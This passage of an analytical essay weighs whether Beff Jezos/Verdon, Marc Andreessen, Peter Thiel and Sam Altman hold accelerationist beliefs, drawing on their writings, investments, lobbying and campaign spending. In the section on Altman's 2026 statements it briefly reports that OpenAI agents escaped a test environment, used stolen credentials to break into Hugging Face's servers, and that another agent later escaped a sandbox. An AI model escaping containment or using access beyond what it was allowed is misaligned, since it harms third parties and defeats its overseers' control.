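The movement advertised the company. Before Forbes revealed his identity, Jezos had called his unnamed venture an "AI Manhattan Project" on Twitter and joked that people would try to ban it if they knew what he was building. The disclosure immediately gave Extropic, a little-known hardware start-up, a famous founder. His doctrine also serves as a sales pitch. Verdon told *Manifold* that the ultimate good is a civilization's total intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying its watts by its intelligence per watt. Extropic's July announcement uses the same formula to measure a nation's strength and names "all Americans" as the beneficiaries.

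Publicity may have mattered less than this suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Normal Computing, which has similar long-term plans for low-energy chips but no movement behind it, had raised $50 million, with Samsung's venture fund among its backers. The comparison is rough, because the companies were at different stages and Normal also sells software to chip makers, but it does show that investors will fund this technology without an ideology attached.

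Verdon's years of writing under a pseudonym are some evidence that he was sincere, since a Google engineer who hides his name gets no promotion, speaking fees or customers from his philosophy. But a pseudonym also makes extreme statements less risky, and Verdon says he made some of them for effect. He told *Manifold* that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character". Because social media rewards extremes, he said, he took the position opposite to the prevailing one, even where his own opinions might lie somewhere in between. He wanted to change AI policy by shifting public opinion, and he believes he succeeded: "we won, right? At least for now." The tweets are therefore poor evidence of how far he wanted to go.

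The 2022 notes are better evidence. Verdon says he wrote them in his last two weeks of holiday, around the time he was founding Extropic, so the company was already on his mind. But he doesn't mention efficient chips in them, and he praises a civilization for using more and more energy, which is an odd message for a company that planned to sell energy efficiency. He also included post-humanism, which a marketing adviser would have cut. Four years later, with the federal money about to be announced, he repeated on a podcast that suffering is not an objective quantity and that the human form is not fixed. These statements won him no customers and are much easier to explain if he believes them.

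His career is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. He left a secure job to build unfamiliar hardware, but founders who have never heard of Land do that every year in the hope of getting rich.

Stronger evidence would come from a case in which the doctrine conflicted with the company's commercial interests, such as a legal limit on the electricity that data centres may use. The limit would benefit the company, whose chips need less power, but anyone who thinks that civilization's purpose is to use more power would strongly object to it. If Congress proposed such a limit and Verdon campaigned against it, his opposition would be hard to explain as marketing.

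## Marc Andreessen and Andreessen Horowitz

Marc Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the browser that popularized the web, and co-founded Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which buys stakes in young companies and hopes to sell them for much more. Among leading investors, he came closest to declaring accelerationism as a creed, and he did so under his own name. By then he owned shares in many technology companies, and almost everything he recommends would raise their value.

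### Baptists and bootleggers

On 6 June 2023 Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", a blog post of almost 7,000 words. Ben Thompson, who broadly agrees with him about AI, interviewed him soon afterwards for Stratechery (*An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*). Andreessen told Thompson that he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin 2023, Fortune).

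Andreessen argues that intelligence has produced nearly everything people value, and that AI can increase that intelligence in every field. He describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It is not alive, so in his view it has no goals and cannot want to kill anybody. He dismisses fears that AI will exterminate humanity, ruin public debate, end employment or deepen inequality. He accepts that criminals will misuse AI, and proposes to stop them with existing laws and defensive AI.

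The argument about wanting is weak, because a chess program wants nothing in the ordinary sense and still takes its opponent's queen. People who worry about advanced AI mostly fear a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, whether or not it is alive.

The political part of the essay borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported Prohibition in the United States because they thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers gained from it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen applies both labels to people who want AI regulation, as SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) notes. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI needs new rules, while the bootleggers are executives who would profit if those rules kept newcomers out.

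Yandle's distinction between Baptists and bootleggers applies equally well to the opponents of regulation. Many people sincerely think that restricting AI would lead to deaths, and investors in AI start-ups make money when nobody restricts it. Andreessen may be motivated by conviction, profit or both.

Andreessen does take seriously the danger that China will lead in AI and spread its methods of control. He wants American companies, scientists and government to work together to win. Yet in a podcast ten days later, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he explained why the free market should decide AI's future. He can hold both views only if the government helps without deciding that future itself, which is difficult when states are competing.

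The June essay makes two of the five claims, the one about acceleration and the one about the harm done by restraining it. Many free-market economists would agree with the essay, and it does not mention Nick Land.

### The machine that "works for us"

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, Andreessen writes that technology and markets together make up "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine". He says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

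Andreessen's account of how the machine runs comes from economics textbooks. Specialization and trade lower prices, which leaves buyers with money to spare. Because human wants have no limit, buyers spend the money on something new, and entrepreneurs employ more people and machines to supply it. Andreessen adds the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea that technological advances speed up later advances, and a second loop in which intelligence and energy increase each other.

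Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land but reverses Land's view that people serve the machine. Land's loop of technology and markets doesn't need customers and can leave humanity behind. Andreessen's loop depends on people wanting things and would stop if they disappeared, so he can write without contradiction that the machine "works for us". He also thinks the upward spiral needs deliberate effort to keep going, whereas Land thinks it needs nobody's consent.

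Andreessen is also less hostile than Land to the welfare state, which Land counts as a brake on acceleration. Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a system that protects the vulnerable, since markets pay for it. But he rejects a universal basic income, which the left-accelerationists came to demand, saying it would turn people into "zoo animals". He praises Richard Nixon's call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, though a president setting a thirty-year target for an industry comes close to central planning.

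| Claim | "Why AI Will Save the World" | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* |
|---|---|---|
| The loop | Barely: AI raises productivity and wages | Yes, in Land's words, but driven by human wants |
| The speeding up | Yes | Yes, under the name of accelerationism |
| The harm done by brakes | Yes: lost benefits, and China | Yes: slowing AI is "a form of murder" |
| The break with the present order | No | Denied, though his figures imply it |
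| The dispensability of the human | No: people own and control AI | No: people are "the ultimate resource" |

Andreessen says that he is no utopian and that change happens only "on the margin", but he also wants to raise everybody to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. The average American uses about 9 kilowatts. At that rate, 8.2 billion people would use about 74 trillion watts, and 1,000 times that is 74,000 trillion watts. Nearly all of this energy would end up as heat, adding about 145 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is more than half of what the planet absorbs from the sun, and it would make the Earth uninhabitable.

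Either the energy figure is rhetorical or Andreessen expects most of the energy use to happen in space. He hopes for 50 billion people on Earth and many more on other planets. The future he imagines is still a far richer version of the present, with companies, customers and liberal democracies. If doctrinal accelerationists must expect a different kind of society, the manifesto is not doctrinally accelerationist, although it uses the name.

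### "A form of murder"

In the manifesto's harshest passage, Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI would have prevented are a form of murder.

Whether the accusation holds depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of AI killing everybody. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would abolish death on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 62 million deaths, or about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If safety work done in that year cut the chance of AI killing everybody by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would save more lives than it lost, even without counting future generations. If AI would instead save 10 million lives a year, a cut of about 0.12 points would be enough.

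Andreessen's conclusion that slowing AI is a form of murder follows only if the danger from AI is close to zero, or if delay would do nothing to reduce it. In the June essay he argued that the danger is close to zero because machines cannot want anything. His conclusion therefore depends on the weakest step in that essay.

Andreessen also argues for speed using the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates. He concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". However, the estimate is an average over the whole economy. Asbestos and leaded petrol also had inventors who kept only a small share, and the public received most of the harm as well as most of the benefit.

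### Saints and profile tags

Andreessen closes the manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints", whose work he recommends in place of footnotes. They include Land and two founders of effective accelerationism, Verdon (listed as @BasedBeffJezos) and @bayeslord. Others are Adam Smith, Bertrand Russell, Andy Warhol, the liberal economist Brad DeLong, and the Ayn Rand character John Galt. Their views conflict, so a place on the list shows little more than admiration for something in a person's work. The list does not include the neoreactionary Curtis Yarvin.

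In 2023 Andreessen and Garry Tan of Y Combinator both put "e/acc" on their Twitter profiles. Reporters noticed the tags at the time but seem to have lost interest since, so it is hard to say whether either man still has his. It matters little, because tags are easy to add or remove, as Andreessen showed with "TESCREAList". A missing tag might mean that its owner changed his mind or only that he tired of the joke.

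The case for calling Tan an accelerationist is weaker than the case for Andreessen. Tan has published no comparable statement of his beliefs, and he has spent years and a good deal of money supporting moderate Democrats in San Francisco's city politics. Someone who expected technology to overturn the existing order would have less reason to get involved in local politics.

### Is the manifesto anti-democratic?

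Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disagreed the day after the manifesto was published, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. On the blog Pixel Envy, *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* describes the manifesto as right-libertarian, deeply pessimistic, and written in absolutes that leave no room for disagreement.

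Much in the text supports the charge that it is hostile to democracy. Andreessen's list of enemy ideas includes "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "social responsibility" and "risk management", which are among the ways outsiders restrain a company. He says that people who hold these ideas suffer from resentment and need help to escape it, which lets him avoid bargaining with them. He adapts a passage from the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, replacing poetry with technology as the "violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Its author, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, helped write the programme of the Italian Fascists ten years later and is on Andreessen's list of "patron saints". Two others on the list, Vilfredo Pareto and James Burnham, taught that a small elite rules every society, whatever its constitution.

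Andreessen's defenders can also quote the manifesto. He writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace", and he counts authoritarianism among his enemies. He objects to experts partly on the democratic ground that they are "unelected" and unaccountable. Following the economist Thomas Sowell, he wants to take people as they are and let them make their own choices. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast that the firm reissued on 1 January 2026, the two partners discuss how technology can support marginalized communities.

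The defenders are right that Andreessen proposes nothing like Land's company-state. The Marinetti passage is an ugly choice, but it is a paraphrase about machines, and a reader can admire Pareto's economics without his politics. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is murder is more serious, because no majority has the right to vote for murder. He never describes a legitimate way for a society to decide to slow a technology down. He might answer that democracies also protect other things, such as free speech, from majorities, but he does not try to show that building AI deserves the same protection.

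Andreessen has not always lived up to the manifesto's praise of free inquiry. According to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, he permanently blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter when Patel, who had interviewed him that year, published counterarguments.

### What the firm owns and what it wants

Andreessen Horowitz has held stakes in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, the French open-model company Mistral and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. In September 2024 it joined a $1 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had founded on the premise that superintelligent AI could be very dangerous. Andreessen's essays imply that this premise is mistaken, but the firm evidently thought the shares might rise in value.

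Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveys 18 of the firm's investments. Johnston chose the worst examples, so they don't represent the whole portfolio. They include a business that runs fake accounts to promote AI-generated advertisements, a tool for cheating in job interviews, and a platform that hosted thousands of deepfake models, 96 per cent of which targeted identifiable women. Such investments give the firm a commercial reason to dislike regulators, since a strict consumer-protection agency would threaten these companies long before it addressed superintelligence.

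The firm's central demand is for a single federal AI law that would override state laws. In December 2025 it published a roadmap for such a law, in which it also asked Congress to punish harmful uses of AI, protect children, set a national transparency standard for models, and fund research and computing. The firm, a large investor in cryptocurrency, also lobbied for federal legislation to legitimize digital tokens, including the law on stablecoins (tokens tied to the dollar) that Donald Trump signed in July 2025.

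Andreessen Horowitz's "American Dynamism" practice, started in 2022, invests in companies that serve the national interest, many of which sell mainly to governments. Its holdings include Anduril and Shield AI, which make autonomous weapons and military drones, and Flock Safety, which sells number-plate cameras to the police.

| Position | Effect on the firm or its founders | Would a strict accelerationist want it? |
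|---|---|---|
| One light federal AI law in place of state laws | Saves its companies money | Yes |
| No licences for building AI | Helps, since most of its companies are small | Yes |
| Freedom to publish open models | Helps Mistral and many start-ups, hurts OpenAI | Yes |
| No tax on unrealized gains | Saves the founders a great deal | Yes |
| Punishment for harmful uses of AI | Would hurt some of its companies | Probably not |
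| Public money for research and computing | Helps | Probably not |
| Military and police contracts | Helps | Probably not |

Belief and self-interest both favour the first four positions, so those positions do not show which is the motive. The firm's acceptance of public money and government contracts is more informative, because someone who thought that governments always choose badly and that politics slows technology down would have some reason to refuse them. But this acceptance conflicts more with Land's doctrine than with Andreessen's, since Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that markets should pay for basic research and national defence.

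Of the firm's proposals, only punishing harmful uses seems to run against its interest, and the firm gives up little by supporting it. Fraud and child abuse are already illegal, and promising to punish misuse later is the usual alternative to controlling development now. The firm's support would be more convincing if it backed a specific bill that threatened one of its own companies.

Andreessen bases much of his manifesto on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, the classic argument for free trade, but in July 2024 he and Horowitz endorsed Trump, who was campaigning on high tariffs. Someone who cared most about technology could accept tariffs in exchange for fewer rules on AI. The New York Times gives a more ordinary reason for the endorsement, Joe Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires, and Kris Yotam's wiki repeats it. The plan would have taxed gains on shares before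 their owners sold them, and a venture capitalist's fortune consists largely of such gains.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that it would have $100 million, support friendly candidates of both parties, and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its main aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the network believes that AI can bring abundance and that a single federal law should govern it, and fears that regulation protects established companies and helps China. These views closely resemble those in the June 2023 essay.

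Leading the Future had raised $75.54 million by 31 March 2026, according to the federal filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million, together about two-thirds of the total, and Brockman and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million. Leading the Future's own figure of more than $140 million included affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Andreessen's firm and its founders gave all of the $25 million that the main committee raised in the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) linked the donations to the industry's fight against state rules.

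Andreessen Horowitz and its founders made more than $115 million in federal contributions during the 2026 campaign, according to a New York Times count cited by the Latin Times. That put them ahead of George Soros, at $102.9 million, and Musk, at $85 million. The total reflects their interest in cryptocurrency as well as AI.

Follow the Crypto, which tracks the firm's smaller gifts, lists $479,534 to the Republicans' Senate campaign committee and $188,600 to the Democrats'. The firm's partners gave to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and to Katherine Clark, the second-ranking House Democrat. The gifts to Democrats came mainly from Horowitz and Chris Dixon, the partner who leads the firm's cryptocurrency investing, while those in Andreessen's name went mostly to Republicans. Companies that want access to whichever party wins commonly give to both.

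The network's largest fight was in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Groups that favour stronger regulation, including the Anthropic-backed Public First, spent $19 million to help him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he said he would not take his cues from either company.

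After that, the network became cautious. A few days before the November election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs on both sides had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. He attributes this to public anger over data centres and jobs.

In November's competitive races, Leading the Future made its largest bet on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two of the network's committees spent $4.8 million on Graham. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the sum at $4.1 million, and PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which counts one committee, puts it at $2.3 million.

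White adds that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the AI groups' total spending at $79 million, most of it before November.

The network can still claim a respectable record. Its two spending arms, one for each party, spent $36 million by 11 November, and PaidForPolitics finds that 69 per cent of their money in the general-election races called by then had gone to winners. Most of those seats were safe. White says the network backs near-certain winners with small sums, which earns their gratitude and improves its success rate. This is a sensible way to buy influence, but people who think they are preventing murder would presumably fight hardest where the result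 was in doubt.

The donations are weaker evidence of belief than their size suggests, because the founders stand to gain financially from friendlier laws. The firm manages about $90 billion. If its two founders personally received 5 per cent of its investment gains, they would recover their $50 million once such a law raised the value of those investments by $1 billion, or a little over 1 per cent. The 5 per cent share is hypothetical, but a return of that order would explain why a donor with no doctrine might have given as much. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) compares the industry's giving, which it puts at more than $180 million, to that of the oil and drug companies, which are not generally thought to be following Nick Land.

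Greg Brockman and his wife gave as much as Andreessen did, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling it "so much of a distraction". Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their gifts by the spring. This may reflect stronger conviction, but Brockman also had thousands of employees and customers to answer to, while a venture firm has fewer.

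### The Yarvin investment

Critics often cite a small investment in Tlon, a San Francisco company, as proof that Andreessen and Peter Thiel sympathize with neoreaction, the antidemocratic movement that Land and Yarvin lead. Yarvin co-founded Tlon in 2013 to develop Urbit, a system in which each user runs a personal server instead of relying on companies such as Google. Thiel's Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz were early investors, reportedly with $1.1 million between them. Yarvin left Tlon in 2019.

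Urbit's design is partly political. Its addresses are property in limited supply. The 256 "galaxies" at the top issue about 65,000 "stars", which issue some four billion "planets" for ordinary users. Critics see a feudal order in this. A planet's owner who dislikes one star can move to another, much as dissatisfied subjects in the system Yarvin proposes would leave for another country. But an investor who had never read Yarvin's blog might have liked the idea of breaking the large platforms' hold on the internet.

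Even if Andreessen Horowitz had supplied all of the $1.1 million, it would have been less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the $1.5 billion fund the firm raised in 2012. Venture firms make many such investments and expect most of them to fail. This one is poor evidence of neoreactionary sympathies, because plenty of investors without them would probably have made it too. At most it shows that Yarvin's opinions did not put the two firms off.

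The New Yorker reported in 2025 that Andreessen had begun quoting Yarvin, his "good friend", on the need for a founder-like figure to take charge of the federal bureaucracy. This shows sympathy with part of Yarvin's programme and is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's criticism of authoritarians. But it falls far short of support for abolishing elections, and many American conservatives want a president to run the civil service like a chief executive.

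Thiel's record is longer than Andreessen's. In 2009, four years before the Tlon investment, he made the remark about freedom and democracy that Land quotes. In 2022 he spent about $15 million supporting the Senate campaign of J. D. Vance, a former employee who had cited Yarvin approvingly the year before. In messages that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin boasted that Thiel was "fully enlightened", though Yarvin had good reason to exaggerate his influence over Thiel.

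Thiel has rejected Yarvin's plan. He told Barton Gellman of The Atlantic in 2023 that he did not think it would work, and that the result would resemble Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia. He also doubted that it would speed up science and technology. On that evidence, Thiel shares Yarvin's complaint about democracy but does not support his remedy.

There are other reasons to doubt that Thiel is an accelerationist. He wants faster progress, but his best-known thesis is that technology outside computing has stagnated since about 1970, so he does not believe that Land's loop has been working well. He also recommends monopoly over competition because he thinks competition erodes the profits that pay for invention.

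Thiel is harder to place than Andreessen on the fifth claim. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, and then said yes. Andreessen, who wants 50 billion people, would probably not have hesitated, though a pause in an interview is weak evidence.

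## Sam Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator when he helped found OpenAI in December 2015, and he has been its chief executive since 2019. Unlike Verdon and Andreessen, he has never professed accelerationism. He once joked to Beff Jezos on Twitter, "you cannot outaccelerate me". The joke had some basis, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably did more to speed up the AI industry than any manifesto. His beliefs are harder to establish, because he has argued both for and against government licensing of AI, and he now wants to limit a technology he is spending enormous sums to build.

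### Before there was a company

Altman's earliest statements deserve extra weight because he made them before OpenAI had investors or customers. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

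This is an early form of the belief in a careful leader, although Altman says only who should win and doesn't mention care. It is weaker evidence than a private remark to a disinterested friend would be, because Altman wanted help from Musk, who feared both AI and Google.

In his December 2017 blog post "The Merge", Altman guessed that people would either become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or merge with their machines. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. The image is very close to Land's picture of mankind as a temporary host, but Land is content with that role, while Altman offers the merger as a way to escape it.

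### For and against licences

In February 2023 Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, and that OpenAI should release weaker systems first to learn from them. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly.

The reasoning depends on what researchers call a compute overhang. Suppose AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving. Researchers could then run a new idea immediately on chips with ten years of improvements, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react. If research continues, they can run each new idea only on the chips available that year.

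This argument treats the supply of chips as outside OpenAI's control, but the company has since worked hard to increase it. Altman could reply that chips already in use are not an overhang. However, a company whose AI could do AI research could switch its chips from serving customers to improving its models, and the more chips it had, the more sudden the improvement would be.

Altman's essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond" was aimed largely at people worried about AI safety, some of whom had seen a draft. OpenAI had good reason to reassure them, since it had just accepted a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft and was less than three weeks from releasing GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the essay to a statement by an oil company that regrets nothing, plans to keep drilling, and promises to behave very well at some unspecified later date.

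Altman had also written that the leading laboratories might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. A month later the Future of Life Institute quoted this line in its open letter and said that the time had come. Altman did not sign, saying the letter lacked technical nuance, though OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Because nobody could have enforced the pause, his refusal to sign is consistent with almost any motive.

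On 16 May 2023 Altman appeared before a Senate judiciary subcommittee, whose members were anxious about ChatGPT but mostly charmed by him. He asked for safety standards, independent audits, and an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote that month with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, exempts weaker systems from licences and audits and calls for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful ones. It also argues that stopping superintelligence altogether would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would require something like global surveillance. Bayeslord had already come to fear such surveillance through Bostrom's work.

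An accelerationist would have opposed licensing, so Altman's testimony is evidence against accelerationism as his motive. It is weaker evidence on whether he was motivated by profit or by concern about careless rivals, because OpenAI was then well ahead and licensing would have suited it either way.

Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate commerce committee. When its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be to the race for AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Prior approval is not identical to the licence he had proposed, but the two are similar enough that his change of position needs explaining. By his own account, AI had become more powerful in the meantime, which should have strengthened the case for a licence. But OpenAI had also lost much of its lead, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released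 a strong, cheap model in January, and the White House now disliked regulation. Profit and the pressure of the race explain the reversal better than any belief about safety.

### The Intelligence Age and the gentle singularity

In "The Intelligence Age", an essay for a general audience published on 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days" (Morris 2024). Two thousand days would end in March 2030 and five thousand in 2038, so the forecast is vague. He warned that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that mostly the rich use. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, asks whether Altman timed the essay to help close the round.

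OpenAI then used the phrase in its advertising. *Introducing the Intelligence Age* explains that the company chose the 2025 Super Bowl for its first television advertisement because so many people would be watching together. The company said it wanted to get the tool "into the hands of as many people as possible". A company selling subscriptions would want the same, so the advertisement is not evidence for or against an accelerationist doctrine.

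Altman stated the feedback loop most clearly in "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), where he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes several loops running at once, in which AI improves research, the research yields better AI and robots, and the robots build infrastructure for more powerful AI. Altman called the help AI already gave his researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

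Altman's loop resembles Land's, but Altman expects ordinary life to survive it. He wrote that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also proposed solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

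OpenAI had several reasons to publish a reassuring essay that month. It was negotiating a new corporate structure with Microsoft and two state attorneys general, part of a $40 billion investment round depended on the outcome, and Meta was trying to hire away its researchers. The essay's claim that the takeoff had begun could attract investors and recruits, and the claim that it would be gentle could reassure officials.

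### "Team humanity"

Altman's statements in 2026 moved towards caution, though some came before the year's worst incident. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it neared systems that can improve themselves.

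In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, used stolen credentials and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information for a task. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told an interviewer that month that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had begun thinking about what comes after superintelligence. By early September he sounded more sober. *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Axios, 2026) reports that he told technology ministers at a G20 summit that OpenAI's leaders were "pragmatic centrists" who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and "doomerism", and were "very proudly on team humanity". OpenAI was about to release its Astra model and needed those ministers' trust.

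On 11 September he went further in an interview with Fortune, saying that the industry could not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way, and that OpenAI could not push much further on capabilities without more progress on understanding and controlling its models (Oreskovic (2026), *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). The next day he endorsed Amodei's plan for a slowdown and promised to match Anthropic's offer of permanent access for outside evaluators (Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Since the interview came first, he was not simply copying Amodei, although he may well have known the plan was coming.

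*Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 14 September Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety rules but did not want to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to raise capability significantly. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after another agent escaped a sandbox.

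On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed a common limit on how far AI may surpass people. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that companies must show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. A convinced accelerationist could not hold this position, because it allows AI development to stop.

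Altman and Brockman suggest measuring models by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities of one half and one eighth to two words that then occur, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had chosen each word from four equally likely options. Stronger models have lower perplexity. The measure is easy to check if every company runs the same test on the same text, but it can't be used to tell whether a model will steal credentials. They would therefore base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

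Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company trapped in a race should want checks and penalties most. The omission may only mean that the proposal is at an early stage. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, is less patient and wishes there were someone who could do something about the speed of AI progress.

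### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Much of the press described the dispute as a battle between effective altruists and accelerationists.

The story has some basis. Two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner had also just co-written the CSET brief on costly signals, which contrasted Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot with the "frantic corner-cutting" that followed ChatGPT's release. Altman complained to her about it. Toner has since said that he then misled other directors to try to remove her from the board.

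However, the directors' complaint was about Altman's honesty, and their later accounts agree on this. CBS News reported that Toner, testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, said there was no single cause but a "pattern of behavior" relating to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever, another of the four, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year. He later signed the letter asking for Altman's return, to keep the company from being destroyed.

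Mira Murati, the former technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, had worked to release OpenAI's products and was not regarded as a decelerationist. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her complaint that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and the next "completely the opposite."

Emmett Shear, a self-described doomer who ran OpenAI for a few days, wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, also ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development and attributed the removal to a loss of trust. Shear's statement is the better evidence because he had good reason to call the removal a victory for safety, while OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and never published it in full.

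Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. According to the Daily Journal, he also doubted that candour was the board's full reason for firing him, and pointed out that the directors asked him to come back the next morning.

The employees' revolt can also be explained without ideology. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. Many also liked him or thought the board had behaved absurdly. Altman was not a convincing champion of accelerationism either, since six months earlier he had urged the Senate to require licences for powerful AI models.

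The testimony matters here mainly because it affects how far Altman's statements can be trusted. If Murati is right, he would have told senators, investors and safety researchers what each wanted to hear, whatever he believed, and his essays are little evidence of whether he holds any doctrine. Musk's lawyer suggested much the same to him in court. Witnesses in a bitter lawsuit may exaggerate, but three former colleagues described him similarly, and his reversal on licensing is consistent with their accounts.

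### Money, chips and a new structure

Altman testified at trial in May 2026 that OpenAI had raised "approximately $175 billion" (Lopatto, 2026). In November 2025 he had put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which on average is about as much each year as investors had put in over the company's first decade. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) suggested that access to AI might one day count as a human right, and set the goal of a factory producing a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. That would add up to 52 gigawatts a year, more than a tenth of average US electricity use.

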